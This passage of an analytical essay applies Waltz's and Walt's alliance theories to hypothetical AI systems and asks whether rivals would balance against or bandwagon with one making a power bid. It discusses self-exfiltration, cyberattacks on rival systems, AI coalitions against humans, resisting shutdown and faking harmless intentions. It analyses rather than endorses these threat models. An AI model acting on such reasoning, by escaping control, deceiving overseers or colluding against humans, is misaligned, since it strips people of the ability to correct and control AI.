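# Balancing versus bandwagoning: would rival AI systems oppose or join one that bids for power?

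## The choice that other AI systems face when one bids for power

In international relations, balancing and bandwagoning are two ways a state can respond when another state grows strong enough to dominate the rest. A state balances when it joins the other threatened states against the strong one, and bandwagons when it sides with the strong one. Scholars have argued for decades about which response is more common, and why. The same question arises for artificial intelligence if several very capable AI systems exist at once and one of them tries to take control.

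Suppose that four companies each run an AI system of about equal ability. The systems' goals differ because the companies trained them on different data for different purposes, and because training does not always instil the goals a developer intended. System A starts to act for itself. It copies itself to servers outside its developer's control and breaks into the other three companies' networks. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, an essay on whether the future will hold one dominant AI or many, regards a cyberattack like this as the most obvious and fastest route to dominance. The attacker could delete the competing systems or plant small faults in their code that their developers would struggle to find. He doubts that slower routes, such as winning political influence or outbidding everyone for computing hardware, would work in time if the competitors were only months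 behind. Suppose also that systems B, C and D notice the intrusion before A has finished.

A's attempt is a *power bid*, meaning an attempt by one AI system to gain control that the other systems and humans could not later reverse. A is the *rising system*. B, C and D are *rival systems*, each with its own goals. Each rival has five options.

- *Balancing* means siding with others against the rising system. B might tell C and D how A gets into networks, and the three might then attack A's servers together.
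- *Bandwagoning* means siding with the rising system, from fear or for gain. B might open its own company's network to A because it expects A to win anyway, or because A has offered it a share of whatever they seize.
- *Neutrality* means helping neither side. B guards its own servers, carries on with its work and lives with the result.
- *Buck-passing* means leaving the cost of resistance to others. B wants A to fail, but it lets C and D do the fighting and hopes to come out with its own strength intact.
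- *Reporting to humans* means telling developers or a government what A is doing, so that people can act.

Neutrality and buck-passing can look the same from outside, but if C and D start to lose, only a buck-passing B has a reason to step in. Reporting A to humans is usually a form of balancing because it brings them into the coalition against A, but its value depends on whether they can still stop A once they know.

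Scholars of international relations often use "balancing" more broadly than the definition above. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes external balancing, in which a state finds allies, from internal balancing, in which it builds up its own capabilities. If B hardened its defences against A without seeking partners, it would be balancing internally, which that definition doesn't cover.

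None of the five options shows whether B cares about people. B may fight A because A threatens humanity or because A threatens B's own plans. If B fights for the second reason and wins, it could bid for power itself soon afterward.

### Why the answer bears on AI risk

The success of an AI system that seeks power against its designers' wishes depends partly on its ability and partly on the opposition it meets. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) makes this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and counts other AI systems, including other power-seeking ones, among the possible opponents. According to Millidge, most discussion of AI has until recently ignored these other systems and assumed that a single system would end up in control of everything. In the example, A may be able to outwit its developer and every government and still lose to B, C and D together. If B, C and D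 join A, people face four hostile systems, three of which their owners still trust.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Say that any one system has a 10% chance of making a power bid, and that the chances are independent. A world with one such system then has a 10% chance of a bid. A world with four has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If rival systems reliably oppose a bid, most of these extra attempts fail, and the additional systems make the world safer because they supply the defenders. If rival systems reliably join, the move from one system to four has more than tripled the danger. (Independence is a generous assumption. Systems that share training methods may well share faults, in which case the defenders could be as untrustworthy as the attacker.)

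The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a draft paper on whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, roughly a tenth of them will be aligned and will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is the better prospect. They add that humans could keep some influence even where most systems are unaligned, by joining coalitions as small states do.

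That conclusion depends on which side the other systems would take. An aligned tenth can protect people if the other nine tenths fight among themselves, or if some of them find humans and their allies useful partners. If the nine tenths act as a bloc, the aligned tenth is outnumbered nine to one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their judgment tentative and raise a different worry, that the systems might fight each other for a long time and humanity might suffer as a civilian casualty. So even if the others resisted A, which is the more hopeful outcome, bystanders could be harmed.

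The answer also affects what developers should build. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would band together against any system that seeks too much power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he urges developers to build the technical means for AI systems with different goals to cooperate openly. But a secure channel that lets B, C and D form a defensive alliance would also let them conspire against humans, and Hendrycks concedes that such collusion would be catastrophic.

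Developers face a similar problem over how much freedom to give the systems that might defend them. The post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* points out that other AI systems may be able to check a rogue one only if they are clever enough and free enough to match it. Systems that can only carry out simple human orders might lose to an opponent that plans at superhuman speed. Loosening the controls on rival systems strengthens the defence if they would side with humans, but strengthens the attack if they would side with the rising system. A developer who does not know which side they would take cannot tell whether a given restriction makes the world safer.

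Millidge points out that many of the measures that would stop a misaligned system from overpowering everyone would also stop an aligned system from removing its misaligned competitors. These measures make a world of many systems more likely, and whether that is an improvement depends partly on how those systems respond to one another's bids for power.

### Anarchy and the comparison with states

Theorists of international relations use *anarchy* to mean the absence of any authority above states that could make them keep their agreements, not disorder. Two states can trade peacefully for a century under anarchy, but if one of them breaks a treaty, the other has no police to call. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) put this idea at the centre of the field, concluded that each state must in the end rely on itself for its survival,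 a condition he called self-help.

Joining a stronger power is dangerous under anarchy because the weaker ally has no higher authority to appeal to if the stronger one turns against it. The political scientist Stephen Walt (1985) wrote in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that allying with the dominant state means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence".

Some writers see AI systems in the same position. Hendrycks expects that many AI agents pursuing their own goals would by default produce an "anarchic free-for-all", and he likens it to the state of nature, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for life without government. The likeness is imperfect at the start, because A, B, C and D are under considerable authority while their developers keep control. Companies own them, laws bind the companies, and engineers can retrain or delete them. Their situation is anarchic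 only to the extent that this control has failed.

The comparison with states applies sooner to AI systems' dealings with each other, though. Suppose A offers B a third of everything in return for help seizing power. No court would enforce that agreement, and if the bid succeeded, no court would be strong enough to. So from the moment of the offer, A and B relate to each other roughly as two states do, even if B's owners could still switch B off.

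AI systems differ from states in four main ways. An AI system can copy itself exactly and without limit, while a state that wants more soldiers must wait some twenty years for them to grow up, as Hendrycks's figures for human reproduction imply. AI systems can act and communicate far faster than governments, although Millidge notes that training a successor still takes three to six months. One system might also inspect another's code. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) relays an example in which a system that wants paperclips reads the code of a system that wants staples and finds a commitment to share the spoils. No foreign ministry can inspect another government's intentions this way, and today's AI systems are too opaque for it. Finally, AI systems have owners who may be able to switch them off, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard it as an open question whether humans could reliably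 detect and disable a dangerous one.

Each of these differences could push a rival system, B, toward either opposing the rising system, A, or joining it. Copying lets A grow quickly, but it also lets A's victims survive in backups. Speed helps a coalition form, but it also helps A finish its attack before the coalition is ready. If B is under human control, it might report A at once because its owners would reward it, or help A in order to escape their control. Readable code would mainly change how far B could rely on A's promise.

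### Three theories, and how far anyone has applied them to AI

Waltz held that states tend to oppose any state that gathers too much power, whatever its intentions. Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, replied that states ally against threats, and that power is only one of the things that make a state threatening. Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Waltz and Walt had in mind states that want to keep what they have, and that states that want more will often join the stronger side for a share of the gains. Walt uses "bandwagoning" to mean aligning with the source of the danger, which suggests giving in, whereas Schweller includes states that join eagerly and under no threat. The definition given earlier, "from fear or for gain", covers both.

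Very little of the literature applies the terms balancing and bandwagoning to AI systems that act for themselves. Most work on AI and international relations treats states as the actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a system of deterrence between governments that possess or seek advanced AI. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines governments whose AI models trade strategic moves faster than officials can follow, but the models still work for the governments. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) defines balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing, and tests which of them language models recommend to states. A model's advice that a small country should balance against its neighbour reveals little about what the model would do if another model offered it a share of power.

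*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer by applying Waltz's reasoning to how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, where restraint left one model open to exploitation by its opponents. But the models are acting out a conflict between states, and their own survival is not at stake.

*The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) defines balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing for any "agent" that faces a rival, and scores each move by a numerical measure of the power every agent would hold afterwards. In its worked example, an alliance against the rival is the strongest available move. Bandwagoning does badly because it would lower the rival's own score, so the rival would probably refuse the help. This is a toy example with a handful of agents, but the same point applies to AI systems. B can join A only if A accepts its help, and a system that expects to win alone may prefer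 to keep everything for itself.

Writers who discuss AI systems taking sides mostly don't use the terms "balancing" and "bandwagoning", but Hendrycks's Leviathan and the coalitions that Millidge expects to form against a leading AI are both forms of balancing. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* instead predicts that several equally capable systems with different goals would ally against humans, whereas others hope that humans could play them off against each other. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, expects advanced systems to settle on terms that give each at least as much as it could have won by fighting. That would be stranger than bandwagoning as Schweller describes it, since every system would join and none would need to be the strongest.

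## The case that rival systems would unite against the rising one

Waltz's theory gives B, C and D a reason to resist A even if they have no goodwill toward anyone. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), reduces the theory to the assumptions that states are the main actors under anarchy and that they want most to survive. Waltz derived the rest of the theory from these two assumptions.

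### How Waltz gets from survival to balancing

A state under anarchy must rely on itself, so it has to treat a neighbour's growing army as a possible danger, even if the army is purely defensive. It therefore watches its position relative to other states. Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* that states put maintaining their positions in the system ahead of gaining as much power as they can.

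In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz treated power as a means to security and thought a state could have too much of it. He disagreed with Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, who thought statesmen always strive for more power. A very weak state tempts others to attack, while a very strong one frightens others into arming and pooling their forces. On this account, even states that want only to be safe will end up in arms races and opposing alliances.

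A middle-ranking state may have a choice between a stronger and a weaker coalition. If it joins the stronger side and that side wins, it has helped create a power that no longer needs it and that nobody can restrain. If it joins the weaker side, its partners need it more and have reason to treat it well. Waltz concluded that states free to choose will join the weaker side, provided its combined strength is enough to deter an attack, a condition that matters a good deal for AI systems.

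Waltz's book contrasts this with a contest for the leadership of a political party. Once one candidate looks like winning, the others line up behind that candidate. Bandwagoning makes sense there because defeat does them little harm and the winner has jobs to hand out. States behave differently because a state that loses may cease to exist. B's response to A's bid therefore depends a good deal on which kind of contest B thinks it is in. If A would delete B or rewrite its goals after winning, B is in the position of a threatened state. If B expects to carry on much as before under A's control, it is closer to the defeated candidate.

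Waltz later summarized the conclusion as "success leads to failure". His examples were France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler. Each looked as though it might become dangerously strong, and an opposing coalition formed and stopped it. He added that rulers still try to dominate because they persuade themselves that clever diplomacy will let them avoid this outcome.

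Waltz compared his theory to a theory of markets, which can explain the pressures on firms without predicting what any one firm will do. His theory likewise describes the pressures on states and what is likely to happen to those that ignore them, but it doesn't predict that a given government will balance at a given time. That may be enough to explain three centuries of European history, since a coalition that forms late can still win. Napoleon had beaten most of the continent's armies before a coalition defeated him. But a successful power bid is by definition one that the others can't later reverse, so a tendency to balance that appears only in the long run would be no help against a bid that succeeds in a fortnight.

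### The same argument about AI systems

Millidge reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning from strategy games. He thinks several AI systems of roughly equal power are more likely than a single dominant one, partly because the leading developers are closely matched and partly because AI systems may not improve themselves quickly enough to pull far ahead. With current methods, each fixed reduction in a model's errors requires doubling the resources, and the chips and electricity for the next doubling take months or years to arrive.

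A small lead could still compound. In empire-building games such as *Civilization*, a player with more land gets more cities, which produce more soldiers, who take more land, until nobody can catch up. Computer-controlled empires tend to let this happen, but human players see it coming and gang up on the leader. After several rounds of diplomacy, they usually settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. Millidge expects advanced AI systems to behave like the human players. One system might beat any single rival, but it could not beat several at once.

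He acknowledges that the comparison is weak in places, since players can talk to one another instantly and care about little except winning, whereas historical rulers had slow messengers and other concerns. AI systems would communicate as quickly as the players, but it is much less clear that they would be as single-minded. Millidge's argument depends on their single-mindedness, because he assumes systems that try to maximise their power relative to one another. He also notes that in a game one player's gain is another's loss, while real AI systems might prefer to divide up an enormous quantity of energy and matter in proportion to their strength. A system that cares about its absolute holdings could find such a division attractive even if it left A supreme. But any arrangement that leaves A supreme is dangerous for a state of the kind Waltz had in mind, however much that state gains from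 it.

A blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum starts from the bleaker premise, which the blogger does not necessarily accept, that most advanced AI systems will be maximisers, each trying to fill the world with one thing. A system that wants paperclips everywhere and a system that wants pencils everywhere can't both succeed, so each is a mortal threat to the other as well as to humanity. The same goes for successive versions of one product. If an update changes the goal from blue paperclips to red ones, the old version gains nothing from the new one's success. Since developers constantly update their software, every such system has limited time to act before it is replaced.

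The blogger turns this into a simple model, in which a system's chance of final victory is its chance of overcoming humanity divided by the number of comparable systems, itself included, that would then fight each other. Suppose A is the only such system today and has a 1% chance against humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of systems grows by half, then after three years A has an 8% chance divided among about 3.4 contenders, or 2.4%, so it should wait. With the growth rates swapped, waiting three years leaves A with about 0.4%, so it should attack at once, while its chance is 1%. The blogger thinks the second case is more realistic and so expects a run of early, badly prepared bids, which would alert humans and other systems well before a competent bid.

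This hostility leads to two kinds of balancing. A system has reason to inform on its competitors, because that removes an enemy and earns human trust. Whenever one system came close to a takeover that would destroy everyone else, the others would have to set aside their conflicts and help humanity stop it, then do the same to the next contender.

But the hostility also makes any alliance fragile. In the blogger's example, two systems that co-operate against humanity each have a 50% chance of winning the struggle that follows. If only one betrays the other early, its chance rises to 51% and its partner's falls to 10%. If both betray early, they have 20% each. Early betrayal therefore improves a system's chances whatever its partner does, so both betray. The conclusion depends on a single percentage point, though. If betraying a partner that waits gave a 49% chance, a system that trusted its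 partner to wait would do better to wait too. Readers of the essay also objected that sufficiently advanced systems might avoid the fight by merging their goals, for instance by agreeing to make 70% red paperclips and 30% blue.

### An alliance or an institution

Unlike the coalitions described so far, which form when a threat appears, Hendrycks's AI Leviathan would exist beforehand. He borrows the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which members of a group band together to keep down anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm thought weapons helped make this possible among humans, because a small person with a weapon can threaten a large one. In the AI version, many systems and the people who consent to take part would hand some of their power to a collective in return for protection and order.

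This differs from Waltz's account, in which states balance because no such body exists. A working Leviathan would partly end the anarchy that drives his argument. It also has to be in place early, and Hendrycks compares it with the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security and which has relied on patches ever since.

Hendrycks's case is in tension with his argument in the same paper that the mechanisms behind human co-operation will tend to favour co-operation among AI systems and leave people out. AI systems can repay one another's favours when humans have little to offer, and they are more likely to regard one another as members of the same group. If that is right, they may be good at forming a collective but unlikely to include us in it. Hendrycks recognises this danger and wants humans to keep a place inside the Leviathan by making AI systems depend on them in some way,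 but he expects competition to weaken that dependence.

*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, quotes with approval a looser claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said that humanity can contain a Dr Evil because most humans are good, and he thought it likelier that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" than that one system would become far more powerful than everything else. He reaches the same conclusion as Waltz, but by assuming that most AI systems, like most people, will be good. If training goes wrong in the same way at several companies, Altman's argument fails, but Waltz's may survive because it doesn't require states to be good.

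The chapter's own reasoning is closer to Waltz's. Its model is the United States Constitution, which set institutions against each other so that none had to be trustworthy. If AI systems have different goals and each is a small player among many, each gains from a framework in which it can trade with the others. Each therefore has an interest in stopping anyone who would overturn that framework, but only while all of them remain small.

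### What the rivals need before they can balance

Waltz could assume that states want to survive, but an AI system might not want to. The Foresight Institute chapter cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's suggestion that almost any advanced system would want to continue to exist and to acquire resources, because both help with most goals. This is plausible for a system with large, long-term aims, but a system that cares only about finishing its current task has much less reason to care who holds power afterward.

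Even a system with long-term aims might value its goals more than its own existence. If system B wants the same future as system A, it loses little when A deletes it. Two systems could easily share goals if their companies trained them on similar data with similar methods. States are different, because citizens would not usually regard annexation by a like-minded neighbour as a kind of survival. So the fear that drives balancing among AI systems should be strongest where their goals differ most. Schweller's separate objection in *Bandwagoning for Profit* is that what a state hopes to gain can matter more than what it fears to lose.

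B, C and D must also notice the bid in time and agree on a response. Unlike tanks on a border, a system that copies itself to a few rented servers and plants small faults in its competitors' code may leave no sign that anyone connects to a power bid. Waltz himself doubted that several powers would respond well to a threat. He argued that when there are only two great powers, each knows that the other is the danger and that nobody else will deal with it. When there are five, the danger is spread out, responsibility for meeting it is unclear, and a clever aggressor can gain ground without alarming everyone at once. He mentions Hitler and Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, as leaders who could think, or desperately hope, that a united opposition would not form, though in both cases it did, at enormous cost.

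Waltz is an awkward source for the argument that a world of many AI systems is safe. His theory predicts that the others will eventually resist the strongest, but he thought that two powers kept the peace better than several, largely because several tend to miscalculate and to leave the work to each other. In the four-company example, B can always hope that C will report the intrusion. Faster communication would help the three to co-ordinate once they had decided to act, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to let somebody else go first.

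Finally, the rivals must be strong enough together to beat the rising system, A. Hendrycks says that a Leviathan would be useless if one agent were more powerful than the rest combined, and he thinks this could well happen, since wealth and power are often highly concentrated. Suppose the four systems have 100 units of capability in total. If A has 35 and the others have about 22 each, any two of them can beat it together. If A has 45 and the others have about 18 each, all three have to join, and A wins if even one holds out. At 55, A wins whatever they do. A could also start lower and outgrow its rivals. If its capability grows by 20% a month from 35 while the others stand still, it passes their combined 65 during the fourth month.

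These sums overstate the coalition's strength, because they assume that its members' strengths add up. They may also overstate A's advantage, if some cheap weapon lets the weak hurt the strong. Hendrycks worries that no such weapon will exist, because AI systems may be too robust to destroy easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the time A needs to attack with the time a later system needs to catch up and defend itself.

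A rival facing a much stronger opponent may reasonably give up. As *Bandwagoning for Profit* notes, Waltz wrote in 1979 that the strong may deter the weak from pressing their claims because "it is not sensible to tangle with them". So rivals are most likely to balance early in a bid, when there is the least evidence of it, and their incentive to do so weakens as the evidence improves.

The ability to survive a first blow might extend that period. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made conquest among the great powers nearly impossible, because a state can deter a stronger enemy by keeping enough weapons to make that enemy fear retaliation. Backups stored offline might do something similar for B, if they let it return after A had deleted its running copies. This would deter A only if the restored B could do it serious harm, and A could seize the computers B would need to run on as a precaution.

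### What a victorious coalition would do about people

Even if B, C and D notice A's bid, unite and win, humans might still not be safe. Waltz observed that allies usually share a negative interest, fear of somebody else, and that they diverge once positive interests are at stake. After defeating A, the three would have no common enemy unless they decided that humanity was one.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay gives an example of how that might happen. Systems fighting each other would be happy to let humans destroy one of them, but they would all resist a measure that threatened every system, such as shutting off the electricity grid. Cutting the power is also how the blogger suggests humanity might defeat many hostile AI systems at once. So humanity's most complete defence would give the systems a reason to balance against humans.

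The resistance could itself be disastrous. The Foresight Institute chapter points out that if any actor, human or AI, came to believe that another was about to take over the world, it would have an interest in destroying that actor first. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and the belief would be enough to start a war even if the takeover were impossible. Under Waltz's theory, balancing would have worked, because A would fail to dominate the world.

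People would do better if some members of the coalition were aligned with them, and the chance of that depends on how many systems there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. With fifty independent systems, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent. With four, as in the example of A, B, C and D, it is about 66%. Four systems are still better than one, which has a 90% chance of being misaligned, but an aligned system would have to win the argument against as many as three others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that survival may take a critical mass of aligned systems, so their case for many systems is much stronger for a large population than for the handful that the largest developers might produce.

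## The case that the response depends on how threatening the rising system looks

Walt (1988) argued in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that power alone cannot explain alliances, using figures like those for 1950. The United States then produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and the United States also had the stronger navy and air force and a clear lead in atomic weapons. Most of the other major powers sided with Washington, though they should have leaned toward Moscow if states simply lined up against the strongest power, as a plain reading of Waltz suggests. Walt saw the same problem in the First World War, when Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia had dropped out and the United States had joined, the coalition had 51.7%, so the stronger side was still gaining members.

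Walt argued that states balance against threats. Germany was weaker than its enemies, but its aggressive behaviour made it more dangerous. He presented this "balance-of-threat theory" as a refinement of Waltz's theory, with power as one of four things that make a state threatening.

### What makes a state threatening

Walt describes the four components in a chapter of *America Unrivaled* (2002), a book on American dominance after the Cold War.

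- *Aggregate power* is a state's total resources, such as its population, wealth and armed forces.
- *Geographic proximity* matters because armies are hard to project over long distances. A neighbour is more worrying than an equally strong country across an ocean.
- *Offensive capability* means the specific tools for harming others, such as mobile long-range forces or an ideology that might spread and bring down their governments.
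- *Perceived intentions* are what other states think a state means to do. Concessions won't satisfy a state bent on conquest, so its neighbours have little choice but to unite against it.

An increase in any one of these makes balancing more likely if the others stay the same. Walt admits that nobody has found a valid way to add them up. His theory therefore predicts that an aggressive system would meet more resistance than a mild one of equal strength, but not whether a strong, mild system would meet more than a weak, aggressive one. This also makes it easy to explain any alliance afterward by picking whichever component fits. Schweller objects that Walt's definition of bandwagoning leaves out states that join the stronger side for profit.

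### Why threatened states usually resist

Walt gave two reasons in 1985 for expecting balancing to be the usual response. One is that it is dangerous to trust a dominant power's goodwill. The other, which Waltz also gave, is that a new ally matters more to the weaker side.

In the earlier example in which A has 45 units of capability and its three equal rivals share the other 55, A wins if even one rival stays out. A therefore needs only B's neutrality and has little reason to offer B much in return for help. C and D cannot win without B, so they have to listen to it about how to fight and what to do afterward. Once A is gone, neither of them is strong enough to coerce B, whereas A could coerce B as soon as it won.

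Walt also thought that balancing alliances need less persuasion to hold together, since each member is defending itself. The weaker partner in a bandwagoning alliance needs the stronger one to show, by giving something up, that it won't turn on its partner.

A state is more likely to balance if it is strong, if allies are available, and while the outcome is still open. When these conditions are missing, states tend to give in. A weak state can do little to change the result and mainly needs to end up with the winner. According to the reading notes on Walt's book in *Literature Review* (2011), states should bandwagon with the likely victor of a war.

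The few most capable AI systems would correspond to strong states. A small, outdated model on a single company's servers would resemble a weak state, and it might be no use to a coalition even if it opposed the rising system. A system can find allies only if it can reach other systems and they believe what it tells them. A rising system could prevent this by cutting the connections between its rivals or forging messages between them.

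A could also try to make its victory look certain before it was. If B, C and D each conclude that A is about to win, each has a reason to join it, and A would then win because they joined. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt notes that if bandwagoning were common, empires would be easy to build because each conquest would bring in new followers. They would also be fragile, because a small setback could set off a wave of defections. This fragility would help AI systems less than states, because A would want to delete or rewrite its followers before a setback gave them a chance to defect.

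### The four components for AI systems

Walt wrote his list for states, and none of the writers on AI discussed so far has adapted it. The adaptation below is untested.

Aggregate power would be the computing power a system controls and the number of copies it can run. Computing power is probably the better measure, because copies cannot run without hardware. B might find A's total hard to estimate, since stolen servers look much the same from outside as they did before the theft.

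Physical distance matters little to a system that can send itself around the world in minutes. Closeness depends instead on whether systems share networks, hardware or a developer. If A and B run in the same cloud company's data centres, a single flaw in that company's software might let A reach B. A military system on an isolated network would be far away even in the next building. States cannot change their neighbours, but A can become B's neighbour by breaking into its network, and a company can make them neighbours by connecting both to the same customer's files. A shared developer also brings two systems closer, since one stolen password might open both, although similar training may leave them with less to fear from each other.

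Offensive capability would be the ability to disable other systems, for example by deleting them, corrupting their successors' training data or cutting off their electricity. A might also have something like Walt's contagious ideology if it could change a rival's behaviour just by sending it the right text.

Some defences would be threatening too, because a defence that stops retaliation makes it safer to attack. Chinese, Russian and European leaders objected to American plans for missile defence, and Walt thought they were right to see a danger to their own deterrents. If A made its servers impossible to break into, B would lose its means of hitting back, so B would have reason to worry even though A had done nothing to it.

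B's perception of A's intentions would depend on whatever evidence it has, which could include A's statements, its past behaviour, what its developer trained it to do and, if the technology allows, an inspection of its internal workings. Developers and independent evaluators might hold much of this evidence, and B would know only what they published or what it could find out for itself.

Under Walt's theory, a strong system that seems to have no hostile intentions toward its rivals may meet little resistance. The most important modern evidence for this is the experience of the United States.

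### Why few states balanced against the United States

By 2000 the United States accounted for 55% of the defence spending of the world's seven most powerful states and 80% of their military research and development. Waltz's theory implied that American alliances would weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed and that other major powers would start working together to restrain the United States. Some signs of this appeared. The French foreign minister complained of an American "hyperpower", and Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001. But no important ally left, NATO took in three new members, and nobody made a serious effort to build an anti-American alliance.

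*Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* (Walt, 2000) explained why other states had done little to balance against the United States by combining the theory of threats with the theory of collective goods, which are benefits people enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. Each state might like to see American power checked, but it had reason to leave the work to others. The threat was also mild. Two oceans separated the United States from the other major powers, which were close to one another and worried more about their neighbours. None of them expected an American invasion. Still, *American Primacy* (Walt, 2002) pointed out that the strongest state always looks somewhat threatening, and it urged American leaders to keep reassuring other states.

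The political scientist William Wohlforth gave another explanation in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World*, his chapter of the same book. He argued that above some concentration of power, opposing the leader would do a state more harm than good. Napoleon's France was above this threshold for some years, when even Russia, one of the few powers still free to resist, worked with him against Britain. The other powers united against France only after they saw in Spain and Russia that it was weaker than they had thought. On this view, the United States escaped opposition mainly because it was too strong to oppose.

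Walt accepts part of this. He thinks growing power provokes more balancing up to a point and less beyond it, as resistance starts to look futile. But he also argues that a state with nothing to gain from submission might as well try to organise a coalition, however poor its chances. If he is right, a dominant A that openly planned to delete its rivals would unite them against it, whereas Wohlforth's argument implies that A could stop hiding its intentions after passing the threshold, because its rivals would see no point in fighting.

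The American case cannot settle this, since the United States was both very strong and comparatively mild. It also was not making anything like a bid for power. Wohlforth observed that American dominance was the existing order, so a coalition against it would have been the side trying to change things. An AI system bidding for power would be trying to overturn the existing order, as Napoleon was. The American case therefore supports only the claim that capable states will tolerate a much stronger one if they do not expect it to attack them. This is still worrying, because an AI system could become the strongest while everyone tolerated it and then bid for power.

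B might tolerate A's rise and still strengthen its own position. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes "leash-slipping", in which states that do not fear an attack build up their forces so that they can run their own foreign policies. Similarly, B might protect its servers and refuse to depend on A's tools just to keep its freedom of action. If A later turned hostile, B would be harder to defeat, even though it had never set out to balance against A.

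### How a rising system could look harmless

If resistance depends on perceived threat, a rising system can weaken it without becoming any less dangerous. Walt writes that aggressive states have done this by hiding the extent of their ambitions, bribing potential members of the opposing coalition, or making concessions to only one opponent. His main example is the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck, who fought three wars between 1864 and 1870, unified Germany and transformed the balance of power in Europe without provoking a coalition. An AI system could use similar methods by taking over one company's computers, stopping for a while, and treating the other companies' systems very considerately.

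Reassurance is harder, because anyone can promise good behaviour. Walt therefore advised American leaders to make concessions that involved real sacrifices, as the Clinton administration did when it dropped its opposition to a German candidate to head the International Monetary Fund. He suggested looking for issues on which letting weaker states win would require some sacrifice, but not much.

That is sensible advice for a well-meaning state, but a deceiver can make small sacrifices too. If A gave B 5% of its computing power, the gift would prove little, since A might expect to take it back within a month. Giving B the means to shut A down would prove much more, because a system planning to betray B would be reluctant to do it. A would also have less need to be generous as it grew. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Walt expects a single dominant state to depend less on its allies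 and rely more on temporary coalitions.

The simplest reassurance A could offer its rivals is that it is targeting only humans. Suppose A has copied itself to thousands of stolen servers and gained control of a large cloud company and several power stations. B, C and D can see this, and they intercept A's plan. In one version, A plans to delete B, C and D, and in the other, it plans to remove the engineers and officials who could switch it off but leave the other systems alone. A's computing power, access to its rivals and ability to harm them are the same in both versions.

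In an example with invented numbers, B values carrying on as it is now at 100 and being deleted at 0. It thinks that B, C and D together have a 70% chance of stopping A, and that A will delete them if they fail, so resisting is worth 70 under either plan. If B stands aside, A wins. Under the first plan B then gets 0, so it resists. Under the second plan B expects to keep running in a world that A controls, which it values at 80, so it lets A go ahead. Humans lose control under either plan if A succeeds, but only the first gives B a selfish reason to stop A.

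A system that cared about people would value the second outcome much less and would resist both plans. Even a selfish B might hesitate, since A would control the electricity and chips that B needs, and A's intentions could change once it no longer feared humans.

But a misaligned B might also think that humans were the greater danger. Its developers look threatening by Walt's components. They control its hardware, have access to every official copy, can delete or retrain it, and may have announced when its replacement is due. The political scientist James Morrow, whom *Literature Review* quotes, notes that a state may ally with a threatening one because both face a threat from a third. If B joined A for this reason, it would be bandwagoning with the rising system but, by Walt's logic, balancing against humans.

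### When the rising system can fake its intentions

One objection is that A could have written the second plan for B to find. States also lie about their aims, but an AI system may be better placed to do so. Ministers resign and clerks leak documents, while thousands of copies of A could keep to the same story for as long as it suited them. A might also have behaved well for years because its developer was watching. If this kind of evidence is so easy to fake, B would be foolish to base its choice between opposing and joining A on it.

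The reply is that B knows this too and can assume the worst. Suppose B gives a probability p to the second plan being genuine, and A will delete B if the plan is a fake. Standing aside is then worth 80p to B, while resisting is still worth 70, so B will tolerate A only if p is above 87.5%. That is a lot of confidence to place in a document that A had strong reason to forge. Distrust can therefore lead B to resist even when A looks harmless.

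It does so less well against a stronger opponent. If the three rivals have only a 30% chance of stopping A, resisting is worth 30, and B will stand aside if p is above 37.5%, so A's deception can be quite poor and still work.

Rivals that ignored declared intentions would have to judge A by its power, its access to them and its ability to do harm. This would bring Walt's theory close to Waltz's, and B would resist strong systems whether or not they meant any harm. Resisting a harmless system might be the safer mistake when a power bid is irreversible, but a harmless A that noticed its rivals preparing to attack might strike first.

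B also has no better reason to trust C and D than to trust A. If it assumes the worst about all of them, A is just the largest of three dangers, and spending its strength against A might leave it exposed to the other two. Walt observes that states facing several unclear threats tend to stay neutral or hedge. Before the Second World War, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe did not balance vigorously against Nazi Germany, partly because they also feared one another and the Soviet Union. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* he adds that the slow response to Hitler ended once events made Hitler's aims clear. General suspicion would therefore turn into a coalition only if something singled A out, and an act such as an attack on another system would do this more convincingly than anything A said about its plans.

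## The case that rival systems would join for a share of the gains

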